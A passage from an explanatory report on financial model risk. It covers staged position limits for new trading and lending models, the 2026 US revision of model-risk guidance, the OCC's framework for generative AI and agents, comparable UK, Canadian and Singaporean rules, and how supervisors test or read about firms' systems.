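| 2 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £1 million | £100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | £3 million | £300,000 | 30,000 |

The first stage takes ten trading days and the second takes 27, so the program reaches full size after about seven weeks. At 30,000 orders a day, it would then need roughly another four years without a failure or a material change to support a failure rate of one in 10 million. Until then, the firm relies on the position limit because it doesn't have enough evidence to rule out the failure rate it fears.

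The 10% assumption deserves the most scrutiny. If the shares fell by 30% before the firm could sell, the loss at full size would be about £960,000, including the cost of selling. A program that sells short needs a different calculation because a price can rise without limit. The firm also needs a separate limit on turnover or losses to contain rapid buying and selling.

If the firm runs five such programs on the same news feed, one bad story could make them all fail together and cost £1.5 million. The committee should then either divide the £300,000 among the five or set one limit for their combined position.

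The committee should also write down what happens after a wrong order. A simple rule would return the program to the first stage until someone finds the cause. Without such a rule, the people who want to raise the limit will argue that the error doesn't count.

A lender can set its first limit in the same way, but has to keep it for much longer. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples, which earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, will risk $400,000 on a new model. It plans for a failure in which 30% of borrowers default. The average loss per loan would then be 0.3 × $4,000 − 0.7 × $300, or $990, so the limit is about 400 loans.

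At 200 loans a day, the lender would reach this limit in two days and then wait a year for the full results. Data on early arrears could justify raising the limit sooner, but 400 loans provide little evidence. If 1% of borrowers normally miss their first payment, the lender should expect four missed payments, and seven would not be unusual. A cautious lender would spread the 400 loans over several months and use the old model for the rest.

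### What US guidance has asked for since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance on models that US banks had used since 2011. Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new guidance SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's letter numbers. The OCC published the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13.

The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but the agencies say that a smaller bank with many or complex models may also need it.

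The table compares the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, with the 2011 covering letter.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People with the expertise, independence and standing to challenge it |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model, its changes and the available data |
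| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| List of models | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is common practice |
| Effect of ignoring the guidance | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

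In the new text, the agencies keep the validator's power to refuse, still calling for people with enough influence "to effect any change". But they have weakened the separation between builders and validators. They now say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management, although they still warn about conflicts of interest.

The loss of the annual review matters particularly for credit models because their first full results arrive about a year after release, when a yearly review would cover them. A bank that now reviews a model only after it changes could leave those results unexamined. The guidance still recommends monitoring, but the bank chooses how often to do it.

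A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies accept that it may have to use one earlier, for example because of an urgent business need. The bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is sensible if a lender's old model has stopped working. But most builders think their own project is urgent, so the bank should have someone else decide whether it is.

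The narrower definition of a model leaves out some rules that can do serious harm. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had a rule that automatically refused every applicant without a green card. Such a rule involves no statistics, so a bank could validate its credit score thoroughly and never apply the guidance to the rule.

Although the guidance is not enforceable, the agencies say in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

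### The argument over the change

The agencies say the new guidance reflects 15 years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry, and lets banks focus their effort where the risk is. This is a reasonable aim. Suppose a bank has 400 models and spends ten working days a year reviewing each one, a total of 4,000 days. If only 40 models affect important decisions, the bank could spend 40 days on each of those and two on each of the others. That would take 2,320 days and give the important models four times as much review time.

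Much depends on whether banks spend the time they save in this way. Under the old guidance, a validator could tell an impatient manager that examiners expected an annual review. Now the validator has to persuade the manager without that support, and the manager can reply that ignoring the guidance alone will not bring criticism. Supervisors have also generally become slower to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for such criticism.

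The sharpest disagreement is over generative AI (such as language models) and agents. The agencies left both out of the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", but kept ordinary machine-learning models in. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks now have to work out many of the problems themselves. A bank still has to control the risks, as both the agencies and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* point out.

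There is a fair case for the exclusion, because a review designed for a fixed formula would miss a good deal in a language model, whose answers vary and whose provider may change it. But novelty is usually a reason for more checking before release. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that she expected banks' other risk-management practices to support the adoption of these systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. She also asked for a review of whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future". State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

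In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, the agencies promised a request for information (a public call for comments) "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a May note from the law firm Goodwin, still describes the request as planned. It had probably not appeared by mid-November, since *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, covers the year's main supervisory documents and does not mention one.

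In a separate published request about its examinations of banks' computer systems, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A risk committee faces a similar question before a staged release, but this request does not replace the broader one that the three agencies promised.

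### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that, following an executive order, US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence. The title is therefore misleading to readers who know the term's older meaning, a machine far more capable than people.

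The framework sorts uses into four tiers by factors such as how serious and reversible a decision is and how independently the system acts. Real-time credit decisions fall in the top tier, and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also wants examiners to consider whether human reviewers have the information, time and authority to reject or halt an action.

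Steptoe note the OCC's concern that a single validation before release may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes after an update. The framework gives a validator good arguments for continued testing but little extra power to insist on it, because it creates no new requirements and the OCC says it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

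The UK's rules for banks have stayed closer to the 2011 US approach. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to have their models independently validated and to name a senior manager responsible for model risk. Whoever approves a model is responsible for seeing that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that recommends refusing a loan.

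Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its revised guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must rate each model's risk and match the depth of review to that rating. OSFI agrees with the US agencies that review should be proportionate to risk, but it does not exclude the newest systems.

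In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including their use of generative AI and agents. Firms would rate each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, then choose tests and human oversight to match. They would have a 12-month transition period after MAS issued the final version.

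All three approaches leave the firm to decide how many tests are enough, and none gives a general failure rate that a trading or credit system must meet. This is defensible, since a wrong £750 order and a wrong £80,000 loan call for different standards. But a supervisor can then judge a firm's evidence only if the firm has first written down its own target.

### Where supervisors test a system and where they read about it

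Supervisors learn about most systems from documents and interviews. In September 2026 the umbrella group for US state bank supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers for its members' examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, an examiner might ask for lists of software and approved tools and for records of recent changes. These records can reveal a tool that a supplier added in a routine update, but they don't show whether the tool works.

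Federal supervisors have been asking banks what limits their agents have, who approves the agents' actions and how staff would shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which cites Reuters. Under its framework, the OCC also looks for test results, including those from staff who deliberately attack a system, but the bank supplies the evidence.

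The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, which began in 2025, lets selected firms try out systems on real customers under controlled conditions, with advice from the regulator and a technical partner. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The firm runs the test and remains responsible for the system, and taking part does not mean that the FCA has approved it.

Published evidence about the scheme's results is limited. The FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor practice don't show how many failures the scheme prevented. Participation is also voluntary, and a firm with weak controls has little reason to let its regulator observe it.

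Supervisors in the EU supply their own test cases for some capital models. Each year the European Banking Authority has banks run their models on the same hypothetical trading portfolios, and supervisors compare the results. A bank whose estimate of risk is far below the others' has to explain why. Banks can't choose cases that suit their own models, though the comparison would miss an error that most banks share.

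A supervisor could similarly test trading controls or credit refusals by sending each firm a few hundred artificial orders or applications with known defects. Reviewing documents is a poor substitute for this test. After the software bug of January 2021, Citigroup's records could have accurately described the design of its check for duplicate orders even though the check was switched off.
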